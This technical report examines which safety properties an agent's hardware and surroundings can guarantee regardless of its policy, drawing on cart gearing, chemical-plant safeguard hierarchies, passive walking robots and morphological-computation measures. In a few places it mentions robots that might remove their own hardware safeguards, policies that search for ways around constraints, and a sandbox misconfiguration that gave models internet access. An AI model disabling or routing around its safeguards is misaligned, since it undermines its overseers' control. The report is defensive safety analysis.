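# Safety Properties Carried by an Agent's Body and Environment Rather Than Its Policy

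## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that acts, such as a robot, a driverless car or a program that operates a computer, chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. Whether the system does harm depends on the policy, but also on things outside it, such as the strength of its motors, the tools it can call, the objects in the room and the networks its computer can reach. Much research on AI safety aims at an aligned policy, meaning one that pursues what its designers and users intend, even where nothing forces it to. An older engineering approach is to build the machine and its surroundings so that a bad choice does little damage. How much safety can this older approach provide? The answer may change as systems gain capability (the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, including by unusual means), and it bears on whether well-designed surroundings could ever make an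 aligned policy unnecessary.

### A slow cart and a staircase

Take a delivery cart with an electric motor, running indoors on a level floor. Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, give the equation for a small commercial motor that could drive it. The current I in the motor's windings changes as

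dI/dt = (u − kγv − RI) / L

where u is the voltage that the controller commands, k a constant of the motor, γ the gear ratio, v the speed, R the resistance and L the inductance. The driving force is γkI, so without current there is no push. As the cart speeds up, the spinning motor generates a voltage of its own, kγv, which opposes the supply. Once kγv equals the highest voltage the supply can give, the steady current is zero and the cart stops accelerating. Its top speed is therefore the maximum voltage divided by kγ. With the values in the hopping study (48 volts, k = 0.126, a gear ratio of 100) that comes to 3.8 metres per second, which is a run. Raising the gear ratio to about 270 brings it down to 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace.

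The calculation does not depend on how the controller picks u, so the same upper limit applies to a careful planner, a random number generator and a program written to ram people.

Any of the three can still drive the cart to the top of a staircase, because the gearing doesn't restrict direction. At walking pace the cart has about one joule of kinetic energy per kilogram, and falling down a three-metre flight of stairs adds about 29 more. The speed limit also no longer holds on the stairs, because the calculation assumed a level floor and no push except the motor's. The policy therefore cannot override the gearing, but it can take the cart to a place where the gearing no longer protects anyone.

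### The loop between policy, body and environment

Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, describe such systems as a loop. Sensors deliver a signal, the policy turns the signal into an action, and the physical world turns the action into a new state, which the sensors then pick up. The last step is a probability distribution:

p(next state | state, action)

The transition function p(next state | state, action) gives the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action just taken. The policy π(action | signal) gives the chance of each action, given the signal the agent receives. The chance of moving from one state to another is the sum, over all signals and actions, of the chance of the signal in that state times π(action | signal) times p(next state | state, action). The policy only weights the terms of this sum, so it can make a next state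 more or less likely by favouring some actions, but it cannot produce one for which p is zero under every action.

Zahedi and Ay put everything physical into a single "world", including the camera and the motor. Only the signals, such as the camera's pixel array and the number sent to the motor controller, are on the agent's side. For questions of safety, it helps to split that world into body and environment. The body is the hardware through which an agent senses and acts, and the environment is everything else outside the policy that affects what an action does. Different people usually control the two. For example, a hospital that buys the cart decides which corridors it runs in but does not design the gearbox. For a software agent, tools and interfaces serve as the body, and the computer system it runs in is part of the environment. A constraint is any feature of the body or environment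 that limits which outcomes the agent's actions can produce.

The boundary around the policy is less firm than the notation suggests. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues follow the usual convention in reinforcement learning (training by reward), which defines the world as whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily. An agent may still be able to change such things slowly or with effort. In a 2026 forum post announcing a robot safety laboratory, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson warn that robots with access to their own hardware could remove its safeguards. They present this as a risk to investigate and report no case of it. In the cart example, this would mean a policy that uses a tool to change γ.

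At one extreme, the action has no effect on the next state, and p(next state | state, action) reduces to p(next state | state). Every safety property then holds for every policy, but only because the agent can't do anything, including anything useful. Zahedi and Ay measure how much of a behaviour the body and environment produce, using the distance from this extreme and from the opposite one, where the next state depends only on the action.

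### Three relations between a constraint and safety

People who say that a machine is "safe by design" can mean quite different things. The division below is this report's own.

- A constraint can guarantee a property for every policy. Suppose that from each state in some safe set, no available action leads out of the set. The sum above then gives zero probability to leaving it, whatever the weights. Such a property is policy-independent: it holds for any policy as long as the stated assumptions about body and environment are true. The cart's top speed on a level floor is an example.
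- A constraint can make safe behaviour the default. Body and environment then produce a safe outcome under weak or ordinary control, though another policy could destroy it. High gearing tends to make wheels hard to turn from outside, so a cart that receives no command stays put on a gentle ramp, until a command to drive sends it down. Mechanical walkers that stroll down a slope with no motor or controller are the best-known case of this default stability.
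- A constraint can make a safe policy easier to learn. If the cart sees an edge from two metres away and takes ten sensor readings a second, it gets about 14 readings before the edge at walking pace and five at a run. A learner with more chances to correct itself should need fewer falls to find out how to avoid them. What it has learned, however, is in the policy.

The difference appears when someone replaces the policy or trains it further. The speed limit holds under any new policy. The parked cart is safe only if the new policy leaves it parked, and the learned caution about edges may disappear. All three examples involve the same gearbox, so asking whether hardware is safe makes little sense without naming the property and the policies in question.

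### Action safety and decision safety

The cart's two hazards also differ in kind. A forum post of August 2026 on physical AI (AI that acts through robots, vehicles and drones) distinguishes action safety from decision safety. Action safety means keeping movements within physical limits, which includes avoiding collisions, excessive force and moving joints beyond their range. Decision safety means choosing an action that is right in its context. For example, a robot that gently sets a soft toy on a hot stove stays within every limit on force and speed but still does something dangerous.

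According to the post, existing methods handle action safety well, mostly regardless of the model, while almost nothing guards the decisions of the large general-purpose models that now control robots. Others agree about the imbalance. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), from the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes decades of robot safety research that dealt almost entirely with narrow tasks, where designers could define safety clearly, for example as not hitting anyone who enters a factory robot's workspace. Alt and colleagues note that current standards cover only immediate harm on impact, so they don't address a robot handing a knife to a toddler. All three sources come from people building this field, who have an interest in finding it neglected.

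Action safety is not fully solved, though. Alt and colleagues also report that most applications in which a robot must touch things still require fences or similar equipment. These protect people largely by keeping them away from the robot, which would not work in a kitchen.

One of the post's examples suggests why tighter physical limits often cannot ensure safe decisions as well. Chest compressions during resuscitation may break ribs, and the same force applied to a healthy person is an assault. A force limit low enough to prevent the assault would also prevent the resuscitation, because the two acts differ in the person's condition and the purpose of the push, not in the force used.

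Still, the boundary can move. Avoiding the stairs depends on the policy's judgement until someone puts a locked gate at the top, after which it is a property that holds for every policy unable to open or break the gate. Turning a decision into a constraint in this way usually requires someone to foresee the hazard, and each hazard has to be handled separately.

### Guarantees in software, estimates in the world

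The same post argues more broadly that constraints that give guarantees in software give only estimates in robotics. Developers of software agents can run an action in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer), try it in a dry run, or roll the system back afterwards. They can also test on an exact copy of the software's world, because that world is itself data. Robotics has counterparts to all of these, but a simulator never matches reality completely. A robot's log contains what its sensors registered, which may differ from what happened, and a safety filter relies on the same imperfect information. Even stopping, the standard safe response in software, can be dangerous for a robot such as a drone in mid-air.

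Much of this is right, and the point about exact copies is hard to dispute, but the word "guarantee" is too strong. seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart), is one of the most thoroughly verified pieces of isolation software and has machine-checked mathematical proofs. Its developers still write that proofs of this type "can never be absolute". Their published list of assumptions includes the hardware, the code that starts the machine, and direct memory access, by which devices read and write memory without going through the processor. *What the Proofs Assume* adds that seL4's hardware model is known to miss some channels through which information can travel. The proof that secrets do not leak covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, where one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

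Ordinary sandboxes have no such proofs, and they can fail through mundane errors. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had connected its models to the open internet during security tests in which the models had been told they had no access. Rollback restores only what is inside the system, so it cannot recall an email that has already been delivered.

The claim also understates how reliable physical guarantees can be. The cart's speed limit does not depend on a sensor or a simulator, and a mechanic can check the assumptions behind it with a voltmeter and a look at the gears. Physical and software guarantees are both conditional, but they differ in how many conditions they have and how easily anyone can inspect them. Software usually does better on that count because engineers built all of it. For the open-ended hazards of a household, physical or digital, the list of conditions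 has no obvious end.

### The ranking of safeguards

Chemical engineers have a well-developed scheme for comparing safeguards by what they depend on, which grew out of industrial disasters. In 1974 a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, caused one of the worst vapour-cloud explosions ever. The process converted only a little of its raw material on each pass, so a large stock of hot, flammable liquid kept circulating under pressure. Ten years later a toxic intermediate escaped at Bhopal in India, and many companies found that they too were storing hazardous materials for convenience. Trevor Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, summarised the lesson as "what you don't have, can't leak". Plants should use less of the dangerous material, or a milder one, before adding equipment to control it.

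*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) traces the idea to Kletz's work in 1978 and sets out four classes of safeguard, using a lawn mower as one example. The same four classes apply to the cart.

| Class | What it relies on | Hendershot's lawn mower | The cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | The hazard is absent or too small to matter | A string trimmer, which has no blade | Gearing that keeps it slow; a floor without stairs |
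| Passive | A device that works by being there, with no sensing or moving parts | The deck that covers the blade | A fixed barrier at the stairs |
| Active | Detecting a problem and responding to it | A switch that disengages the blade when the user lets go | An edge sensor that cuts the power |
| Procedural | People following rules and training | Steel-toed shoes and safety glasses | Staff who keep the stairway door shut |

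Inherent and passive safety are easy to confuse, and Kletz uses fire protection to explain the difference. A water spray is active, because someone or something has to turn it on and the valves may stick. Insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that does not burn is inherent, because there is no added protection to fail or be left off.

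Hendershot ranks the categories from most to least reliable as inherent, passive, active and procedural, "usually (but not always)". A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Replacing a flammable, toxic solvent with carbon dioxide removes the fire risk, but the new process needs high temperature and pressure, which bring their own risks. The slow cart is likewise inherently safer in collisions but no safer near stairs.

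The ranking has had legal force in the United States. The eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, as they stood in June 2026, required refineries and chemical plants with large enough stocks of listed substances to consider the four classes in that order and document the result by May 2027. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed in February 2026 to stop requiring this analysis at existing facilities, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026).

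Neither Kletz nor Hendershot was writing about AI; this report makes that comparison. On their scale, a policy trained to stay away from stairs sits nearest the procedural end, since safety depends entirely on the agent behaving as trained. That is a reason to look for safeguards higher up the scale. But the scale assumes a hazard that does not search for ways around the safeguards. Hendershot describes a vessel built for 200 pounds per square inch around a reaction that can reach 120 at worst. Chemists can calculate that maximum, and it stays the same over time. Designers of an AI system's environment have to estimate the worst that any policy could do there, and that worst case may become more severe with each more capable model.

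### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory from mechanics, information theory, control and alignment can prove claims about every policy, which testing cannot do, but it cannot show that a real machine satisfies the assumptions. Formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as seL4's developers put it.

Experiments with robots, learning systems and software agents test those assumptions on real hardware and code. A single policy that gets past a constraint refutes a guarantee, but a hundred that fail don't show that a more capable one would also fail. Records of deployed and tested AI systems include failures that no experimenter thought to test, but they seldom allow a clean comparison with the same system without the safeguard, and companies choose much of what becomes public. Engineering case histories cover decades, long enough to show owners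 removing a safeguard or trading it for speed. These histories involve boilers, mowers and reactors rather than agents trying to defeat their safeguards, so they are better evidence about the people who maintain constraints than about an agent working against one.

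## How a walker without a controller stays upright

A mechanical walker on a ramp has no policy, so whatever keeps it upright must come from its body and the ground. Gravity, inertia and contact produce its motion without motors or control, which is called passive dynamics. McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, took the idea from a two-legged toy that rocks from side to side as it walks down a shallow slope. McGeer worked out why such a machine settles into a steady gait and built one to check the theory. The analysis starts with a wagon wheel without a rim, which is simpler than a pair of legs.

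### A wheel without a rim

A rimless wheel rolls on the tips of its spokes. The hub swings over the spoke on the ground like an upside-down pendulum until the next spoke strikes. The blow acts at the new point of contact, so it cannot change the wheel's angular momentum about that point. It does destroy the part of the hub's motion that points along the new spoke, into the ground. McGeer gives the fraction of the speed that survives as

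η = 1 − σ²(1 − cos 2α₀)

where α₀ is half the angle between neighbouring spokes and σ² depends on how the wheel's mass is spread out. If all the mass is at the hub, σ² equals 1 and η is simply cos 2α₀. McGeer takes a half-angle of 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) as typical of human walking. For that angle η is cos 0.6, or about 0.825.

Each impact therefore removes about 17% of the speed and 32% of the kinetic energy. On level ground nothing replaces the loss and the wheel grinds to a halt. On a slope the hub drops by the same height at every step, so gravity adds the same amount of energy each time. Asano (2026), in *Stability Principle Underlying Passive Dynamic Walking of Rimless Wheel*, combines the loss and the gain in one line, which in McGeer's notation is

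K_next = cos²(2α₀) · K + ΔE

where K is the kinetic energy just before an impact and ΔE is the energy gained in one step. The loss is a share of what the wheel has, while the gain is fixed. A wheel that rolls too fast loses more than it gains and slows down, and one that rolls too slowly speeds up. The energy settles at ΔE / (1 − cos² 2α₀), here about 3.1 times ΔE. With one-metre spokes and a 4% slope, the hub would move at about 1.2 metres per second just before each impact and 1.0 just after.

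The equation also implies that an error in the wheel's energy shrinks to 0.68 of its size at each step. A small error in speed shrinks by nearly the same amount, because the impact and the descent each multiply it by about 0.825. The descent reduces the error because a fixed amount of energy adds less speed to a faster wheel. A wheel that starts 10% too fast is about 7% too fast after one step and 1.5% too fast after five, although it has no sensor to measure its speed.

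The wheel needs enough slope to carry the hub over the top of each spoke. Asano's formula for the minimum, α₀ tan² α₀ in McGeer's notation, gives about 2.9% for this wheel. A very slow start can also leave it standing on two spokes. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), describe simulations in which the wheel either came to rest or soon reached the steady roll, which it reached from "a huge range of initial conditions". One reason is that the next spoke is always in place, whereas a two-legged walker has to bring its next leg forward in time.

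### Cycles, maps and basins

Engineers describe steady walking as a limit cycle, a repeating motion that nearby motions approach if the cycle is stable and leave if it is unstable. To study the cycle, they consider the walker's state once per step, for example just after a foot lands. The step-to-step map, or Poincaré map, takes this state and gives the corresponding state one step later. A steady gait corresponds to a state that the map leaves unchanged.

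Close to that state, the map multiplies each kind of small error by a fixed number, called an eigenvalue. The gait is stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. If an eigenvalue is negative, the error changes sign at each step. The rimless wheel has only one eigenvalue, the 0.68 worked out above.

Eigenvalues apply only to small errors. The basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the walker settles into the gait, determines how large an error it can recover from. If the walker starts outside the basin, it falls or ends up in some other motion.

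This once-per-step view of stability allows a walker to be unstable within each step. *Essentials of dynamic walking* (Wisse, 2004) contrasts this view with the usual approach in robotics, in which strong motors force each joint along a prescribed path. A passive walker topples over its supporting leg throughout the step but stays up as long as the errors shrink from one landing to the next.

### McGeer's machine

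McGeer's test machine had stiff legs about half a metre long, joined by a hinge at the hip, with semicircular feet. Small motors lifted the feet so that the legs did not scrape the ground as they swung forward, but gravity drove the walking itself. McGeer started the machine by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into the gait that suited the slope. On a 2.5% slope it walked at 0.46 metres per second.

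McGeer calculated three eigenvalues for that slope, one for each way a small error can develop. The last column gives each eigenvalue raised to the fifth power.

| Mode | Eigenvalue | What happens to a small error | Left after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.70 | Walking speed returns smoothly to the one that suits the slope | 17% |
| Swing | −0.05 | The swinging leg's error vanishes almost at once | Practically nothing |
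| Totter | −0.83 | Steps are too long and too short by turns | 39% |

The speed mode is the same recovery seen in the rimless wheel, and its size depends on the energy lost at each landing. The totter mode has no counterpart in the wheel, because the spokes fix the length of every step. It is the slowest mode to die out, and McGeer found designs in which it grows instead.

All three eigenvalues are below 1 in size, so the gait is stable, but the margin for larger errors is small. If someone stood the machine with its legs upright and let go, it would fall over. McGeer calculated that the swinging leg can start at any speed from below zero to more than 150% of its steady value. The supporting leg's speed matters much more, and many passive walkers tolerate an error of only a few percent in it. Still, people could start the machine by hand with little or no practice.

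The steady gait also depends on details of the body. In McGeer's calculations, a small amount of friction in the hip made the gait disappear, which is why the machine's hip axle ran on ball bearings. Moving the legs' centre of mass backward could make up for some friction, but only within narrow limits, and a shift of a few millimetres noticeably changed how it felt to start the machine. So an ordinary fault such as a worn or dirty bearing could stop the machine from walking.

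The theory did not fit the machine perfectly. McGeer had no independent measurement of friction at the feet, so he chose a value that matched the observed step lengths and timings. With that value, some walks were unstable according to the equations, even though they had continued for the full length of three six-foot tables. McGeer suspected that the model of the foot's landing was imprecise. The eigenvalues above come from the same equations, so their exact values are less reliable than the general pattern.

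### The simplest walking model

In 1998 Garcia, Chatterjee, Ruina and Coleman reduced McGeer's biped to the simplest model that can still walk. It has two rigid legs joined by a frictionless hip, a point mass at the hip, and feet light enough to treat their mass as zero. Its only free parameter is the slope γ.

Let θ be the angle of the supporting leg, measured from a line perpendicular to the slope and positive when the leg leans back uphill. Let φ be the angle between the two legs. Time is in units of √(l/g), where l is the leg length and g the acceleration due to gravity, which makes one unit about a third of a second for a one-metre leg. Two dots mean acceleration and one dot means speed. During a step,

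θ̈ = sin(θ − γ)

φ̈ = sin(θ − γ) + (θ̇² − cos(θ − γ)) sin φ

The first equation describes the supporting leg as an upside-down pendulum, which accelerates away from the vertical on whichever side it leans. The swinging leg does not appear in this equation because it has no mass and so cannot push the hip. The second equation describes the swinging leg as a pendulum hanging from a moving hip.

The foot lands when φ = 2θ with the supporting leg leaning forward (the model ignores the moment when the foot scrapes through the ground in mid-step). The legs then exchange roles, and the new step begins with

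θ_new = −θ, φ_new = −2θ

θ̇_new = θ̇ cos 2θ, φ̇_new = θ̇ cos 2θ (1 − cos 2θ)

The speed drops by the same cosine rule as in the rimless wheel, but the angle depends on the position of the swinging leg instead of being fixed by the spokes. The right-hand sides contain only θ and θ̇, the lean and speed of the supporting leg, so these two numbers determine everything that follows.

On slopes below 0.015 radians, a drop of 1.5 centimetres per metre, the model has a stable gait that repeats at every step. *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* (Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues, 2014) describes what happens on steeper slopes. At 0.016 radians the walker limps, repeating its gait every two steps, and at 0.0178 it repeats every four. This period doubling continues until the gait becomes chaotic at about 0.019, where no step exactly repeats an earlier one but the walker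 stays up. As the slope increases further, the chaotic gait visits a wider range of states, until that range reaches the edge of the basin of attraction. Beyond that slope, no stable gait remains and the walker eventually falls.

A change in slope of only 0.004 radians, about a quarter of a degree, takes the model from a regular gait to none. These exact limits apply only to the model. McGeer's machine, which had round feet and heavier legs, walked steadily on a slope of 0.025 radians.

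### Why the basin is thin

Schwab and Wisse mapped the model's basin in 2001, in a study that Wisse's thesis reprints. They divided the possible starting leans and speeds into about 50,000 small cells and simulated one step from the centre of each. They then followed the resulting chain of cells until the walker either fell or settled.

On a slope of 0.004 with a starting lean of 0.2 radians, a walker with a forward speed below about 0.196 (in the model's units) falls backward because it lacks the energy to get over its front leg. At 0.23 it falls forward because the swinging leg does not arrive in time. Schwab and Wisse followed one start at 0.2165, just inside the basin, and it came close to the steady gait after nine steps. The usable range of speeds is therefore about a tenth of the speed itself, and strips of failing starts run through it. Just outside the basin, a walker may take several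 good steps before it falls, so a short trial can make a failing start look like a success.

Obayashi and colleagues attribute the thinness to what happens near the upright position. For each starting lean, only one speed would carry the hip up to the balance point and leave it there. For small angles, this speed is θ − γ. A slower walker falls back, while a faster one passes the balance point, and its surplus speed at the start determines how far it has toppled when the foot lands. The surplus grows exponentially. In the steady gait at a slope of 0.004, it increases more than fortyfold, from about 0.007 at the start of a step to 0.32 at the end, according to Schwab and Wisse's figures.

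Only some states at the end of a step allow a successful landing. Traced backward through the step, this set shrinks toward the balancing speed by a similar factor, leaving a thin region of starting states that allow one step. To take a second step, the walker must land inside this region, and each further step adds the same requirement. Obayashi and colleagues computed the sets for increasing numbers of steps and found that the set for two steps is V-shaped, the set for three has a slit in it, and later sets break up into stripes.

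The V shape comes from timing. A supporting leg that barely clears the top passes it very slowly, while the swinging leg moves at its own pendulum rate, so the legs are arranged differently when the swinging leg lands than they would be after a fast pass. Every upright biped has a similar balance point, and Obayashi and colleagues expect the same mechanism in other walkers, though the shape of the basin may differ.

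The rimless wheel rolls over the same kind of balance point as the simplest walker and still has a large basin of attraction. Its hub topples just as fast, but the next spoke is already in place, whatever the wheel's speed. When Wisse compared the two on the same slope, the simplest walker's basin covered only 0.3% of the starting states from which some control of the swinging leg could keep it walking, while the rimless wheel's basin came close to the maximum.

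### Quick recovery and hard knocks

A walker that recovers quickly from small errors does not necessarily resist large ones. McGeer believed it would until calculations showed otherwise. In these calculations, a typical passive walker could survive a sudden horizontal push at the hip in the middle of a step if the push was no more than about 25% of what would topple a similar machine standing still with its legs locked apart. Above that limit, ranges of pushes that the walker survived alternated with ranges that made it fall, so a harder push was sometimes safer than a gentler one.

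Eigenvalues measure how fast small errors shrink near the steady gait, but not the size of the basin of attraction, the set of states from which the walker returns to that gait. Walkers whose tottering died out slowly, or even grew slightly, could survive a stronger push than walkers with better eigenvalues. In one set of designs, large feet reduced stability against tottering but improved resistance to jostling. Schwab and Wisse later found a similar mismatch in the simplest model, where the slope with the best eigenvalues was about 0.012 but the basin was larger at another slope.

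McGeer concluded from this that a designer might accept a gait that needs "weak" active stabilisation in return for better resistance to being knocked over. The trade makes sense because a slowly growing wobble leaves much more time for correction than a large shove does. If a wobble grows by, say, 5% per step, a controller can measure the error once per step and remove it with small adjustments. A shove that takes the machine out of its basin may make it fall within a step or two, and preventing that takes a fast and forceful response.

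Wisse worked out such a trade for the simplest model by adding a motorised spring and damper at the hip, with the torque

T = −k(φ − φ_set) − cφ̇

where k is the stiffness of the spring, φ_set the angle toward which it pulls the swinging leg, and c the damping. The controller only has to reverse the sign of φ_set each time a foot lands. With k at zero the walker is passive, and with an infinitely stiff spring it behaves like the rimless wheel. In simulation the basin grew steadily as Wisse raised k from 25 to 50 and 100, at some cost in energy, and a sufficiently stiff spring removed the forward falls. A powered robot on the same principle showed the same trend. Backward falls remained, since in this model no torque on a massless leg can supply the energy that the hip lacks.

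All these basins assume a constant slope. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics of anthropometric walkers* (2020) describes a model in which the slope changes randomly at every step, following a bell curve. It notes that with any such variation, however slight, the probability of a fall approaches 1 over time. A bell curve gives even extreme slopes some chance of occurring, so a bad enough sequence eventually comes. A walker that is stable on a constant slope may still last a long time on such ground, and researchers compare walkers there by the average number of steps they take before falling.

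### The same body under another policy

Wisse's spring is already a policy, though a very small one, and it works only with suitable settings. If the setting φ_set is too large, the foot lands too far forward and the walker falls backward on the next step. If a controller used the same motor to hold the swinging leg back, the walker would fall forward during the current step, even if it started from a perfect steady gait.

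A controller can make a gait unstable without changing the gait itself. Estrada Flores and Rosa (2026), in *The Effect of Gait Stability Based on Two Types of Impact Strategies*, simulated a two-link robot that can walk on a surface or swing hand over hand beneath it. They compared ending each step when the foot or hand reaches the surface with ending it after a set time, which is possible for a robot on a wall that can take hold at any moment. Both rules allow the same steady one-step gaits. For the robot they studied, however, walking was stable only when steps ended on reaching the surface.

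The simulation also continued after a fall, since a robot on a power line might pass from above the line to below it. Most of the unstable walks ended in steady swinging underneath. This motion was also stable, but someone relying on the robot's "natural stability" to keep it on top would have been wrong.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) argues that basins of passive gaits are too narrow a measure of what a body contributes once a controller can act. It considers state-action pairs instead. For a simulated runner on a springy leg, the state is how its energy divides between height and speed at the top of each hop, and the action is the angle at which the leg lands. A pair is viable if taking that action in that state leads to a state from which the runner can keep running indefinitely. The set of viable pairs depends on the body and on what counts as failure, and engineers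 can compute it before choosing a policy.

Body design makes a large difference by this measure. A jointed leg whose stiffness varies as it bends had 36% more viable pairs than a leg with a plain spring. It also allowed for a policy that could keep running despite landing-angle errors of up to 20 degrees, compared with 10.75 degrees for the plain spring. In a more detailed simulated robot, where a low-level controller produced the leg's springiness, adjusting that springiness raised the viable share of all pairs considered from 8% to 23%. A better body gives a policy more ways to stay up, but the policy must still choose only viable actions to avoid every avoidable fall.

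The default stability of passive walking therefore holds only within a narrow range of slopes, starting speeds and joint friction. The proofs behind it also assume that nothing except gravity adds energy. Suppose that a motor at the hub of the rimless wheel does work W during each step:

K_next = 0.68 K + ΔE + W

If a controller sets W to replace exactly the energy that the impact removes, this becomes K_next = K + ΔE. The wheel then speeds up at every step until its spokes leave the ground. No theorem about the passive wheel rules this out. A limit on the motor, like the cart's gearing, could cap the speed under any policy, but that cap would not depend on the passive roll being stable.

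## Measuring how much of a behaviour the body produces

A passive walker's body and the slope it walks down produce all of its motion. At the other extreme, engineers build and program an industrial robot arm to suppress any motion its controller did not command. Most machines fall between the two. Roboticists use the term morphological computation for what the body and environment contribute to behaviour that a controller would otherwise have to produce.

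A measure of how much of a behaviour the body produces would help engineers choose between robot bodies. Several such measures exist, but none of them can be read as a safety score. Even if the body produces 95% of the behaviour, it does not follow that a bad policy can spoil only the other 5%.

### Two measures of influence

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a coin that nearly always lands heads has almost none. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Conditional mutual information is the reduction that remains for someone who already knows a third thing:

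I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Here H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Someone who knows only the voltage on the delivery cart's motor can hardly guess where in the building the cart will be a tenth of a second from now. Learning the cart's present position removes most of that uncertainty. Someone who already knows the position gains much less from learning the voltage, because the cart cannot go far in a tenth of a second.

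Let W be the present state of the world (body and environment together), A the action, W′ the next state and |W| the number of possible states. Zahedi and Ay derive two measures of morphological computation, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The state measure, I(W′; W | A) / log₂|W|, is high when the present state carries much information about the next one, even for someone who knows the action.
- The action measure, 1 − I(W′; A | W) / log₂|W|, is high when the action adds little for someone who knows the present state.

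### A world that mostly ignores the action

Suppose the world has two states, 0 and 1, and the current state and the action are independent fair bits. The next state copies the current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise copies the action.

When state and action agree, the next state is certain. When they differ, it follows the state nine times in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The average for someone who knows both is therefore 0.234 bits. Someone who knows only the action can predict the next state correctly 55% of the time and has 0.993 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knows only the state is right 95% of the time and has 0.286 bits. Subtracting gives

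I(W′; W | A) = 0.993 − 0.234 ≈ 0.76 bits

I(W′; A | W) = 0.286 − 0.234 ≈ 0.05 bits

With two states, log₂|W| is 1, so the state measure is 0.76 and the action measure is 0.95. By either measure, the world produces most of the behaviour and the agent very little.

Now suppose state 1 is unsafe and a policy always chooses action 1. From state 0, each step has a 10% chance of ending in state 1, where the agent then stays. The chance of avoiding state 1 for 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the chance that the agent will reach it in that time is about 99.5%.

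The measures don't detect this because they extend only one step ahead and average over actions that push in both directions. An average measure therefore can't guarantee anything about the worst case. The action measure even improves under the harmful policy, from 0.95 to a perfect 1, because an action that never varies carries no information.

### Why the measures disagree

The two measures agree in the simplest cases and contradict each other in several others. The first four rows below come from a two-state model that Zahedi and Ay used to test the measures, and the lamp is an added case.

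| World and policy | State measure | Action measure |
|---|---|---|
| Next state copies the present state; random actions | 1 | 1 |
| Next state copies the action; random actions | 0 | 0 |
| Next state is a coin toss, whatever came before | 0 | 1 |
| Policy always copies the state into the action | 0 | 1 |
| A button switches a lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on; random presses | 1 | 0 |

Neither the state nor the action influences the coin toss. The action measure therefore stays at its maximum, since it falls only with the action's influence, and the state measure stays at zero, since it rises only with the state's.

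The policy that copies the state matters more in practice, because many real controllers are deterministic. If the action is a fixed function of the state, the action adds no information once the state is known. If each state also produces a different action, the action identifies the state, so recorded data cannot separate the influence of the state from that of the action.

Zahedi and Ay found the same problem with a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep turning at constant speed. With no sensor noise and a wide tolerance for error, the controller stopped acting after about two seconds and inertia kept the pendulum turning. When computed from sensor signals, the action measure was about 1 and the state measure about 0.54. With no tolerance for error, the controller corrected the speed at every step, and most people would say that the body contributed little. The state measures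 fell close to zero, but the action measures stayed close to 1.

Part of the disagreement is about where the policy ends and the body begins. Zahedi and Ay discuss a small vehicle, invented by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in which wires run directly from two light sensors to two motors. The body produces all of the steering if the wires count as part of it, but little if they count as a policy. The measures also differ in where they draw this line.

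### Splitting the information into four parts

Two years later, Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, tried to settle the matter by splitting the information that state and action together carry about the next state into four parts. The first is shared information, which either source alone would supply. The second is unique to the state, and the third is unique to the action. The fourth is synergistic information, which is available only to someone who knows both.

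The lamp is a case of pure synergy. Neither its previous state nor whether someone pressed the button is enough to tell whether it is on now, but the two together are. Anyone who can see the lamp can therefore control it completely with the button. Under the state measure, this whole bit still counts as the state's contribution, because I(W′; W | A) is the sum of the state's unique information and the synergistic information.

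Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh therefore propose using the state's unique information alone to measure morphological computation. This is the smallest value of I(W′; W | A) across all joint distributions that match the real one in the statistics of state and next state and in those of action and next state. In their simulations, it fell to zero when the action had the stronger influence on the next state, while the older state measure could remain high.

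The refinement corrects the lamp's score, but the score still does not guarantee safety. In the two-state world above, about 0.71 of the state's 0.76 bits are unique and 0.05 are synergistic. The action has no unique information, even though the agent can use it to bring about the unsafe state almost at will.

### Muscles and motors

Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues applied the measures to three simulated hoppers, each a point mass on a leg that can push only while it touches the ground. They tuned all three to hop to a height of 1.07 metres, simulated eight seconds of hopping and sorted the values of each recorded quantity into 300 bins.

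The simulations were deterministic, so the action measure would have given all of them the maximum score. The measure used instead was I(W′; W) − I(A; S), where S is the sensor signal. It compares the complexity of the behaviour with that of the controller. The state measure is given here in bits, not divided by log₂|W|.

| Hopper | Source of the leg's force | Controller | State measure | Behaviour minus controller |
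|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | Fibres whose force depends on length and speed in a curved, lifelike way | A reflex that responds to the muscle's force after 15 milliseconds | 7.219 bits | 7.310 bits |
| Simplified muscle | Force changes in a straight line with speed and ignores length | The same reflex, retuned | 4.975 bits | 5.153 bits |
| Motor | A geared electric motor | Feedback that follows the muscle hopper's recorded path | 4.960 bits | 4.990 bits |

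The simplified muscle has the same kind of reflex as the lifelike one but scores about the same as the motor, so a simple controller does not explain the gap of about 30%. The curved response of the muscle fibres probably does. The scores over time fit this explanation. All three hoppers score alike for most of the flight, when only gravity and inertia act, and their scores drop on landing. The lifelike muscle's score then recovers and peaks when the muscle is most compressed, while the other two peak in the air.

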